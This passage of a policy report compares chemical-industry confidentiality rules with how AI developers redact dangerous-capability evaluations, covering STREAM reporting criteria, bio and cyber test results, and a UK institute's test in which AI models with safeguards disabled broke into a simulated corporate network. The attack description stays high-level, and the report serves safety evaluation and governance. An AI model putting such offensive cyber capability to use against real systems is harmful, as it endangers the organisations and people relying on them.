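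Penalties should apply only to claims that have no reasonable basis, such as blacking out an overall score as "hazardous" when the regulator has told the company to publish it. A developer that withholds too much in good faith should pay nothing. The earlier calculation about honest claims assumed that a company bears the loss when it gives up a valid secret. With hazardous information, most of the loss falls on other people, so even a small risk of a fine might persuade a developer to publish something dangerous.

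Some of TSCA's protections for companies would work well for hazard claims. A claim should survive if the regulator misses a deadline, and the passage it covers should stay secret until a court has ruled. But the developer should not be allowed to release the model during either delay, or it would gain from the delay as a chemical company does.

A fixed review date for each redaction would be safer than automatic expiry. A hazardous passage doesn't become safe because an employee forgot to renew a claim, and it may become more dangerous as AI models get better at filling in the missing steps. At each review, the developer would have to submit new reasons for the redaction, and the regulator would decide whether to release the passage. If the developer did not respond, the regulator could fine the developer and have its own experts review the passage. A yearly review would be more sensible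 than one after ten years, since a new model can appear every few months. It would take little work if each developer had only a few dozen redactions.

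## Writing a public summary with the hazardous details removed

When part of a document has to stay secret, someone still has to write a sanitized version that the public can use, with the protected details removed or replaced by general descriptions. Chemical regulators have conventions for this, such as partial names for secret chemicals. AI developers have few such conventions, and their reports often omit details that would have been safe to publish.

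### Full and public copies

A company that claims confidentiality for part of a study sends EPA two copies, a full one for the agency and a public one without the protected passages. EPA posts many of these public copies on ChemView, its online database. People can also ask for most non-confidential submissions at a library in the agency's Washington headquarters.

EPA holds both copies, so an official can check whether the company cut more than it needed to. EPA does not always catch bad cuts, and it approved the safety data sheet that a company had reduced to a blank page. Replacing a detail with a general description can keep some of the meaning that a black bar would remove. TSCA requires such a description when a company hides a chemical's name.

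### Names that hide part of a structure

A generic name should hide only as much of a chemical's structure as secrecy requires. Under EPA's *Chemical identity* rule for new chemicals, a company unsure how much to hide can send EPA the real name and some proposed generic names before it files. EPA then has 30 days to accept one or ask for further discussion.

EPA's *Generic Names for Confidential Chemical Substance Identities* (1985), an appendix to its public list of chemicals, shows how this works. One entry describes a polymer made from "(alkylene ether) glycol" and methylenebis(isocyanatobenzene), and gives only the second ingredient's name in full. Manufacturers usually call that ingredient MDI and use it to make polyurethane, and it can cause asthma in workers who inhale it.

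The first ingredient is only partly named. An alkylene ether glycol is a chain of repeating units, each with a few carbon atoms and one oxygen atom. "Alkylene" doesn't specify how many carbon atoms, so the name covers several common ingredients. That number affects properties such as how much water the polymer absorbs, and it is probably what the manufacturer wanted to hide. The entry gives a safety officer enough information to know to check for leftover MDI without giving competitors the recipe.

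Another entry in the same appendix gives only "saturated polyester", marked as provisional. That could be the plastic in a drinks bottle or a resin in paint. Both names protect a secret, but readers can learn much about the possible danger only from the MDI entry.

An AI developer can treat a hazardous test question in the same way, by replacing the name of a virus with a broader description instead of blacking it out. The difficulty is deciding how broad to make the description. Chemists can choose from a vast number of possible structures, but only a few pathogens are serious candidates for weapons. A description that fits just three of them hides little. The writer should list the pathogens that fit everything in the report, not just the redacted sentence, and broaden the description if the list is short.

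### Labels that connect documents

Generic names can make it hard to connect related documents. One company might submit a toxicity study of a chemical, and another might later report that workers handle it every day. If both companies withhold the chemical's name, readers can't tell that the study and the report are about the same chemical.

TSCA addresses this with a unique identifier. According to EPA's *Unique Identifiers for Approved TSCA CBI Claims*, once the agency approves a claim to keep a chemical's name confidential, it must assign an identifier, apply it to other submissions about the same chemical, and use it in public information for as long as the name is protected. EPA set out its procedure in a 2018 notice, *TSCA Chemical Substances; Unique Identifier Assignment and Application Policy; Notice of Availability*. Each year the agency publishes a list of the identifiers and when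 each claim expires. When a claim expires, or when EPA denies it or the company withdraws it, EPA links the real name to the identifier where practicable, so that readers can connect years of documents to a named chemical.

The link can also reveal information to other companies. In an EPA example reproduced by the legal news site JD Supra, Company B reports a substantial risk from Chemical X, which it is using in research. EPA gives the report the identifier it had already assigned to the chemical because of Company A's filing. Company B can then tell, without formally asking EPA, that Chemical X is on the US market. Each company also learns that another is interested in the chemical, and can read the non-confidential information the other has filed.

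Beveridge & Diamond's *Unique Identifiers* explains industry critics' worry that a single document connecting an identifier to a chemical's name could expose everything filed under that identifier. This could happen by accident if one company names the chemical openly while another keeps it secret. EPA can prevent the leak by leaving the identifier off the open document, but then readers of the other documents will not find the open one.

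In AI reports, such labels would be most useful for private tests. A developer could keep the same label on a private biology test until it changes the questions. Readers could then compare scores across models without seeing the questions, and they would notice if the developer dropped a test after a bad result.

Using the same label for a pathogen across reports would be a bad idea. If "Pathogen A" appears in five reports, an attacker can combine what each one discloses about it, and a mistake that identifies the pathogen in one report identifies it in all five. Critics of EPA's system worried that competitors would do this. A developer can avoid the problem by using a new placeholder in every document. Honest readers would lose little, because they rarely need to know whether two questions concerned the same pathogen.

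### Pesticide dossiers in Europe

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making publication routine. Before 2021, people often had to request a pesticide company's safety studies, and in the glyphosate cases they had to sue for them. Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which took effect in March 2021, requires EFSA to publish the non-confidential version of the company's dossier during the assessment, without waiting for a request. A company that wants to withhold information must give verifiable reasons why disclosing it would significantly harm the company.

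The regulation also requires that people be able to search, download and print the published files. Companies must notify EFSA when they commission a study to support an application, which makes it harder to withhold an unfavorable study. AI developers have no comparable duty to announce a test before they know the result.

It is less clear how much outsiders can do with the dossiers. One dossier can contain hundreds of studies, and few people have the training or time to check them. Publication also doesn't cancel copyright or a company's exclusive rights to its data. The glyphosate dispute suggests that a public version that gives the numbers without the methods may be of little use to the people most able to check it.

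### The six groups of STREAM criteria

To write a useful public summary of an AI evaluation, a developer needs a list of what readers should find in it. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, sorts its criteria into six groups. The last column of this table lists what a developer might need to remove from each group.

| Group | What readers should learn | What may be hazardous |
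|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat and ability that the test concerns, the results that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | Names and settings in the sample |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the test's makers wrote and checked the grading rules, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Grading rules that contain correct answers |
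| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used | Specialised prompts and training data |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Scores for individual steps of an attack |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the same test, who they were, and what help or incentives they had, or else why there is no human comparison | Almost nothing |
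| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, what the next models may be able to do, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any serious disagreement | Detailed forecasts of a coming ability |

A test has to meet at most 23 of the 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. For example, a developer describes either human graders or an automatic one, and either gives a human baseline or explains why there isn't one.

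Some of the criteria in the last group ask for information that could embarrass a company without helping an attacker. A report might reveal, for example, that staff had two days to study the results before release and that one of the biologists disagreed with the conclusion. Both facts would affect how much a reader trusts the report, and neither contains any biology. When a company has to remove hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues want a third party to see them and add a statement to the report.

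### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM reporting standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately, then settled their differences with a third. The companies' safety teams could object before the grades became final. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed.

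Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven. None gave sample questions, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusions.

The combined figure makes the individual reports look better than they were. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main models, and others had published one with too little about biology to grade.

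Companies may omit some details, such as those about elicitation, because they are hazardous, but that doesn't explain every omission. Google DeepMind published the margin of error for Gemini's score on SecureBio's virology test but not the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published the human scores but not the margin of error. SecureBio has published the human scores itself, and a margin of error wouldn't help anyone plan an attack.

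Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the improvement mattered. Adding human experts' scores helps readers judge this. The model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison needs a caveat, because the experts had taken a harder form of the virology test than the model had.

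That difference in form matters more in OpenAI's report, where o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. The tie suggests that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. But OpenAI used a form in which a model has to choose only one correct answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a form in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

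OpenAI disclosed that it had used the form in which models pick a single answer, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers had no warning that this easier form might not separate two strong models. The comparison suggests that the easier form had reached its ceiling. This is plausible but not certain, because 59% is well below full marks and OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Still, on a test of 322 questions, a gap of nine percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

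OpenAI could have added a sentence explaining the answer format without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It gave such an explanation for another test in the same report, where it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder.

Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but no sample question. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack, or whether a good answer was a sentence or a page of technical detail. Publishing one redacted question and answer would have made this much clearer while keeping the other 32 private.

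### Model reports in late 2026

All three of those models are now obsolete, and newer reports are better organised in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections for the tests used to assess "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities and for those run only for information. A reader faced with a dozen benchmarks can see which ones the company's rating depends on. The report also has sections on threat models, safeguards and OpenAI's internal use of the models. A change log is also useful, because a company can edit an online report after journalists and researchers have read it.

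Anthropic's September 2026 report included human scores and tests without refusal training, but readers still can't easily tell what result would have changed the company's mind. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about its November report. None of the three reports from spring 2025 met STREAM's similar criterion, so the companies have had well over a year to fix this.

Outside evaluators also publish summaries, which can be more informative than a company's own. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports success rates at four difficulty levels on FrontierCyber, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware.

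| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model is clearly stronger, but oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Perhaps people and AI models find different challenges hard, or perhaps each level had too few challenges for a reliable comparison. A single average would have hidden this pattern. To judge between the explanations, readers would need the number of challenges at each level, and publishing it would not help an attacker.

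Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. This differs from an average success rate, because a challenge counts as solved even if the model succeeds in only one of ten attempts. One success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught. A good summary gives both figures and the number of attempts.

### The UK cyber range report

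One of the more useful public summaries is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026. AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI explains that, unlike its earlier range, this one had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

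Each model started on a machine connected to the network, but had no login for it. It had to take control of the research computers by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). It was given only this goal. The times and costs below are medians for successful runs. The run counts come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

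| Model | Runs solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The number of runs lets readers judge how much to trust the success rate. A model with a 75% success rate would still have about a 3% chance of succeeding in twelve runs in a row, so the result is strong evidence of a high success rate, though not of a perfect one. GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11 counts only "completed" runs. Leaving out any unfinished runs is reasonable if they stopped because of a technical fault, but if they stopped because the model was stuck, 11 of 11 overstates its success rate.

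Defenders can use the cost to judge who could afford such an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin. Publishing that figure could be an attention hazard, since it advertises how cheap the attack was. But AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so an attacker can't simply buy the same service. The warning was also useful to defenders, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks in response.

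AISI describes what the models did without giving instructions for repeating it. Zorz quotes AISI's account of how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. This helps readers judge the danger because it shows that the models did original security research instead of running a known attack. Readers would still have to do that research themselves to repeat it.

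One of the two sentences in the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the safeguards were off and that the results do not reflect public use. The report also discloses a mistake in the test setup. A wrongly configured router let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so nobody can be sure how they would have done without this advantage.

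Other conditions made the attack easier. According to Zorz, the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. This may have mattered, since the models' goal was to recover such a secret. The computers also lacked recent security updates. Their baseline dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13.

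AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. So the test may overstate what the models could do against an alert company but understate what a skilled team could do with them. Readers can judge this only because AISI described both the network and how it ran the models.

AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models, but these conditions also affect how strongly it does. OpenAI's threshold concerns well-defended real systems. Zero Energy was well designed, but it was a small simulation that nobody was defending, and it used none of the cloud services most organisations rely on.

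AISI could fill some gaps in the summary without giving away an attack. For example, it could say how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to solving the range. The summary states that the model did not solve it in any attempt, which could mean that the model made no progress or that it failed at the last step. When AISI reported on its earlier range in April, it included partial progress. Claude Mythos Preview had solved that range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Partial progress is harder to count on a network with no planned route, but AISI could still state which parts of the network a failing model had reached.

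Another gap is that AISI hasn't tested any other company's models on this network, though it expects to test some in future. Until then, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or merely the first that AISI tested.

AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. For a government deciding which threats to prepare for, such help may matter more than whether a model can work alone, because a criminal group with stolen passwords and some experience would not need the model to do everything.

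## Giving different readers different levels of detail

A public summary leaves out details that some people need. A doctor treating a poisoned worker needs the name of the chemical even if it is a trade secret, and a biologist checking an AI developer's conclusion may need the test questions. Tiered access gives different readers different amounts of detail, under different conditions. Chemical regulators have run several such schemes, and few people used the access in those with records of use.

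### Confidential chemical data for officials and doctors

Under the original TSCA, federal employees could see confidential business information if they needed it for their work, but state officials could not. GAO found in 1994 that even the federal staff made little use of it. Most EPA offices were unfamiliar with the data, and those that knew of it didn't use it because getting a clearance and handling the documents was too much trouble. EPA gave the data the same protection as national security information classified as "secret". Staff could discuss a chemical only in secure areas, had to lock up their own meeting notes, and had to erase a computer's memory after using the data on it. Other agencies that wanted a copy had to protect it just as strictly.

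Secrecy also made it hard for officials elsewhere to learn that the data existed, so someone writing a rule to protect workers might never have thought to ask for it. Hampshire found that some of the information behind these precautions had already appeared in newspapers.

In 2016 Congress opened the data to more readers, on conditions set out in Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

| Reader | What the reader must show | Secrecy agreement | When EPA tells the company |
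|---|---|---|---|
| State, local and tribal governments | That they need the data to administer or enforce a law, and can protect it about as well as EPA does | Before access | 15 days before |
| Doctors, nurses, and government health or environmental staff, when there is no emergency | A written statement of need, with reason to suspect an exposure or release | Before access | 15 days before |
| Doctors, nurses, poison centres, public health officials and first responders in an emergency | Reason to suspect an emergency in which the information would help | Afterwards, if the company asks for one | As soon as practicable |

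The emergency rule lets the paperwork wait while the patient is treated, which is sensible when a delay could kill someone. The conditions for states are harder to meet. A state may not qualify if its public-records law would force it to release the data, even if its health department needs the data badly. EPA's statistics on confidentiality claims don't cover requests from doctors or states, so they can't show whether these routes work better than the one that federal staff ignored.

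### Pesticide studies for anyone except a competitor

FIFRA lets the public see safety studies of registered pesticides, but section 10(g) is meant to keep them from companies that could use them to win approval abroad. EPA may not knowingly give a study to anyone who works for a business that makes or sells pesticides outside the United States, unless the study's owner agrees. Anyone asking to see a study must affirm that they aren't seeking it for such a business and won't pass it to one, even through carelessness. Lying in this affirmation is a crime. EPA also records who saw the data and whom they represent, and gives the names to the company that submitted the data.

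This condition depends on what readers plan to do with a study, not on their opinions, so a campaigner against pesticides qualifies as easily as a retired industry chemist. But the condition makes it hard to put a full study online, because competitors could download it without affirming anything. Giving readers' names to the company could also deter scientists who hope to work with it later.

Canada has a similar rule but controls the documents more tightly. Under its Pest Control Products Act, people who want to inspect the confidential test data behind a pesticide's approval must state their purpose under oath or in a formal declaration. They must also declare that they don't intend to use the data, or help anyone else use it, to register a pesticide anywhere. They can then read the data in a government reading room in Ottawa, but can't take a copy with them.

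A reader can spot a badly designed experiment this way but can hardly redo the statistics, which requires the numbers in a spreadsheet and time to work on them. In 2023 Health Canada proposed making the data easier to obtain for research and reanalysis. If an AI developer let outside researchers look at its results on a screen for an afternoon, they would also struggle to redo the statistics.

### Accident scenarios at chemical plants

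The affirmations protect companies from competitors. The closest precedent for hazardous AI findings is a US scheme meant to keep information from terrorists.

According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on a proposed rule change, about 11,500 American facilities hold enough of certain dangerous chemicals that they must write a risk management plan. These facilities include oil refineries, water treatment works and food manufacturers. Each plan analyses accident scenarios, including the worst possible release and how far the harm might spread. Companies filed their first plans electronically in 1999, so EPA could easily have put the scenarios online for anyone to search.

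That summer, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which blocked freedom-of-information requests for the scenarios. It also required the government to study two things before writing permanent rules: how much posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of crime and terrorism, and how much public disclosure encourages companies to prevent accidents.

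The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) found that a collection of data would help criminals choose targets, even if each item was already public. EPA's study found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. The two agencies therefore divided up the plans in a rule of August 2000 and explained the rule in a fact sheet named after the law (EPA and Department of Justice, 2000).

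| Reader | What the reader could see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | Most of each plan, and whether a given address might be in a danger zone | None |
| Anyone in a federal reading room | Scenarios for ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, plus any that could affect the area where the reader lives or works | Photo identification and a signature; handwritten notes but no copies |
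| Qualified researchers | Scenarios, with the facilities' names | No passing them on |
| State and local officials | Scenarios for their own state, and others on request | Official use only |

Officials and researchers who deliberately break the rules can be fined up to $1 million a year, but not imprisoned. A company can publish its own scenarios at any time, and the restrictions then no longer apply to those scenarios.

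The law restricts the form of the information more than the facts. Local officials may tell residents what is in a scenario, in speech or in writing, as long as they don't use the format of the plan or of EPA's database. This makes sense because residents want to know about the plant down the road, while an attacker choosing a target gains most from comparing thousands of plants. At ten facilities a month, one person would need about 96 years to read the scenarios for all 11,500.

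A group of a hundred people could cover every facility much faster, in about a year. *Senators Attempt Balancing Security and Right to Know* (2002), from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, pointed out that nothing stops readers from pooling their notes and posting them online. It also complained that EPA had already put about half of the worst-case section online. The monthly limit relies on visitors' honesty. EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* (2016) explains that the government keeps no register of readers by name to enforce it. Visitors only certify that they haven't exceeded the limit, although a false certification can be a crime.

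These limits would do little to protect a short secret, because a reader could copy a one-page laboratory protocol by hand or remember its most important step. For AI evaluations, such a reading room would suit a large set of results that becomes dangerous when someone compares them, such as scores for many models on each step of an attack.

### Reading rooms with few readers

The government opened 55 reading rooms. Most require an appointment, and visitors give their name, telephone number and the facilities that interest them when they book. Staff check each visitor's identification, watch that nobody copies the pages, and shred the pages afterwards. They keep the sign-in sheets for three years in case investigators need them.

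EPA has to report on this paperwork every few years, so there are unusually good figures on how many people came. The first three rows below come from EPA's 2022 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*, and the last comes from its 2025 successor, *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*.

| Period | Recorded visits |
|---|---|
| Reporting period before 2016 | 227 |
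| 2016–2018 | 76 |
| 2019–2021 | About 30 |
| 2022–2024 | 36 |

In 2016, EPA expected about 300 visitors a year at federal reading rooms and 200 at state and local ones. Most actual visits were to its headquarters in Washington. When EPA contacted several state and local agencies, none had recorded any visits. Visits had already collapsed before the pandemic disrupted the rooms in 2020, and they haven't recovered.

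Readers with a professional need showed little more interest than the public. EPA originally expected 1,500 local emergency planning committees, which prepare for chemical accidents, to ask for the scenarios, but it received 40 requests in three years, according to its 2016 statement. Officials did use the data somewhat more, since EPA mailed an average of 110 disks a year from 2019 to 2021.

EPA attributes the fall in visits partly to a website run by campaigners. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, EPA took all the plans off the internet, not just the scenarios. The Center for Effective Government's *Benefits of Chemical Information Should not be Forgotten* criticizes EPA for removing information that the FBI had judged to pose no unique risk. The campaign group OMB Watch requested the plans in 2003, and EPA refused. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FOI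 Act lawsuit sparks release of environmental records* (2005), OMB Watch sued in June 2005, EPA released the plans about a month later without explanation, and the group added them to its searchable site.

That website can't be the whole explanation, because Congress had exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests, so anyone who wanted to read a full one still needed a reading room unless the company had published it. Inconvenience probably matters more. EPA (2026) concedes that there are few rooms, even in large states, and that they are generally far from the communities at risk. Congress had told the agency to set up a database that the public could read but not copy, which would have solved this problem. More than 25 years later, according to EPA's 2025 filing, people must go to a reading room in person to view a scenario report.

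The address lookup is much easier to use. People enter an address and learn whether it might lie in any plant's danger zone, without seeing the scenario. The lookup received 720 enquiries from 2019 to 2021, about 24 times the number of reading-room visits. That is still tiny for the whole country, so many people either don't know about the service or don't care to ask.

A reading room can be useful even with few visitors, since one journalist or union safety officer can inform thousands of people. The rooms are also cheap. In 2016, when EPA still expected hundreds of visitors, it estimated that the whole access scheme would cost the federal government about $73,000 a year. But there is no sign that EPA tried to find out whether any visit had made a plant safer.

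An AI version of the address lookup could work well for cybersecurity. A hospital could enter the software it runs and learn whether an AI model had found a serious unpatched flaw in it, without learning what the flaw was. The service would have to check who was asking, because an attacker could otherwise enter one program after another until a warning appeared.

### The public data tool

Congress never restricted the rest of each plan, including the facility's accident history and the names of its chemicals, but public access to it has changed with almost every administration.

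In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required chemical facilities to give information about their hazards to anyone who asked. EPA withdrew that rule in 2019, arguing that it had given too little weight to security. In 2024 the agency restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the facility, because about 90% of worst-case toxic releases would stay within that distance. It also launched a website, the Public Data Tool, which mapped the facilities and published most of the contents of their risk management plans, but not the accidental-release scenarios.

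The tool was online for about a year. Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025) reports that EPA took it down late on a Friday in April 2025, after chemical industry lobbyists had demanded its removal. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), which represents health, labour and environmental groups, asked EPA to restore it that month. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed the tool as offline on July 22, 2026.

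EPA proposed in February 2026 to bring the tool back in a reduced form. It would show each facility's chemicals, safety data sheets, accident history and emergency arrangements, but it would have no map, and users could search only by county or facility name. Facilities would no longer have to answer requests from their neighbours. EPA also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that too much openness helps terrorists and hostile states choose targets. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026) argued in response to the same proposal that EPA had not justified the limits, and that they would put workers, neighbours and emergency crews at unnecessary risk.

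There is little evidence for the security argument. EPA wrote in its proposal that it knew of no new data linking publication of the plans to crime. It also cited a database of 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites, which recorded no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant after the 1970s. This doesn't prove that publication is safe, because such attacks are very rare and the most sensitive information has been restricted since 1999, though the tool never contained that information.

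Removing the map would also inconvenience residents more than attackers. A determined attacker can search one county after another, while a resident near a county line could miss a plant just across it. A search by distance from the user's address would serve residents better and make a national list harder to compile.

The reading rooms have stayed open for a quarter of a century, probably because a law requires public access to paper copies. EPA could switch off the data tool in one evening. AI researchers whose access depends on a company's policy could also lose it quickly.

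### Why nobody restricted the H5N1 papers

A plan to give selected scientists the details of dangerous biology research failed before it began. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The government was to create a system for giving the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

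The World Health Organization gathered 22 experts in Geneva in February 2012, and they concluded that no system for sharing the full papers with selected readers could be ready in time. They couldn't settle who would hold the papers, who would qualify to read them or who would decide. Flu laboratories in many countries had a reasonable claim to access, especially where the virus was circulating. The strain that Fouchier's group altered had come from Indonesia, so a US list that left out Indonesian scientists would have been hard to defend.

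The law also complicated sharing the full papers with only selected readers. US export controls generally exempt published research, but sending unpublished details to selected foreigners could require a licence. If a federal agency kept the full papers, someone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials weren't confident they could refuse. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

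In March 2012 the advisory board considered revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The board reversed itself partly because there was no workable system for giving the details only to selected readers, which left it with a nearly all-or-nothing choice. The revisions had also persuaded most members that the danger was smaller and the benefits were greater than they had thought.

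AI developers and governments could avoid this by setting up a restricted tier before they have anything to put in it. They would need to choose who holds the documents, approve the first readers and settle the legal questions about exports and information requests, all of which they can do without knowing the result of a test.

### A court order for 84 chemical notices

In most of these schemes, the government decides who gets access. The lawsuit that Arkema tried to delay, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin*, shows that a court can also give access to an agency's critics. Five campaign groups sued, partly because they said EPA's public files on new chemicals were incomplete or overly redacted. The court issued its order for the 84 complete notices in December 2025.

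A commentary on the legal site Mondaq sets out industry's objections. The groups and EPA negotiated the protective order without the companies whose secrets were at stake, and most of those companies probably didn't know that the case concerned them. The commentary describes the order's safeguards as weaker than EPA's own and says the order offers no satisfactory remedy for an accidental leak. It also argues that complete notices contain far more information than the groups need.

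The companies should have been able to comment on the safeguards earlier. The argument about need is less convincing, because critics have to see the redacted text to show that a redaction is excessive. The companies did get a chance to object at the end, when EPA notified them and they had 30 days to sue. Arkema's suit kept the groups waiting past the original deadline.

Litigation is too slow to be the main way to get information about an AI model, which may be obsolete long before a case ends. It could still serve as a backstop, because a developer has a reason to redact honestly if it expects a judge to let its critics read the redacted passages, even years later.

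### Access to AI evaluations

AI developers already share more with some outsiders than with the public, mostly through voluntary arrangements, and they share the most with government institutes. In August 2024, the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI has similar access, which let it test OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off. Governments can also combine the results with classified knowledge about attackers. But a government may want to promote its own AI industry, and few of these arrangements require a developer to share something it would rather withhold.

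Private evaluators, the next group, work at the developer's invitation, usually under a confidentiality agreement and on a schedule the developer sets. As with the federal staff in GAO's report, formal permission doesn't guarantee that they can do useful work, especially when their access lasts only a few days. They also know that the developer decides whom to invite next time.

Developers also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel. The Forum announced the agreement behind it in March 2025, when its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing this way can work quickly, because a rival's security team already has the skills to use a warning and its models often have the same weakness. But a company that reports a flaw in its own model reveals it to competitors, which gives the company a reason to report late or vaguely.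 Developers outside the channel don't receive the warnings, though their models may have the same flaws.

The chemical schemes suggest that the organizations running these arrangements should all publish figures on how they are used. Without EPA's published visitor numbers, the reading rooms would look like a generous system of public access. The Forum could state how many warnings its members exchanged in a year and how many led to a fix, without describing the warnings. An institute could report how many requests for information a developer refused.

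### Who chooses the trusted readers

Under the voluntary arrangements, the developer usually decides whom to trust. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers mention "trusted researchers", but the company that holds the information can leave out anyone it finds awkward, including its critics, who are often the most likely to notice a weak argument. A developer could share every detail with ten friendly experts and truthfully call the process external review without having to answer a difficult question.

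The 1999 law on accident scenarios handled this better. It required EPA to create a system for qualified researchers, who could come from industry or "any public interest group". FIFRA and Canada's pesticide law get a similar result through questions about the reader's purpose. None of these laws lets a company reject a reader for criticising it.

A signed affirmation is too weak a safeguard for the most hazardous AI findings. Someone planning an attack would sign it, and prosecuting them afterwards would not undo the harm. Readers of these findings need background checks, relevant expertise and a secure place to work, and there must be few of them. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the material, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak among n readers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five readers, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

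The choice of readers matters more when the list is short. A government institute or another body that the developer doesn't control should choose them, using published criteria about security, expertise and conflicts of interest. The developer could object to a reader who works for a competitor or has leaked documents before, but would have to give that body its reasons. On a panel of five, at least one place could go to a scientist nominated by public interest groups. That scientist would have to pass the same checks and keep the same details secret, but could tell the public if the evidence doesn't support the developer's conclusion.

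Some critics will refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement because it can make discussing the subject at all risky. If they mention something they learned elsewhere, the company may claim it came from its documents. The agreement should list the protected details and leave readers free to use anything already public. It should also protect each detail only as long as it stays hazardous, or readers could be barred from discussing facts that everyone else is discussing.

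## What AI laws let developers redact

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish what they find when they assess a model for catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027 and 2028, and many developers have signed a voluntary European code. All four sets of rules let developers remove sensitive details from what they publish, and none requires an official to check whether they removed too much.

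### What California makes developers publish

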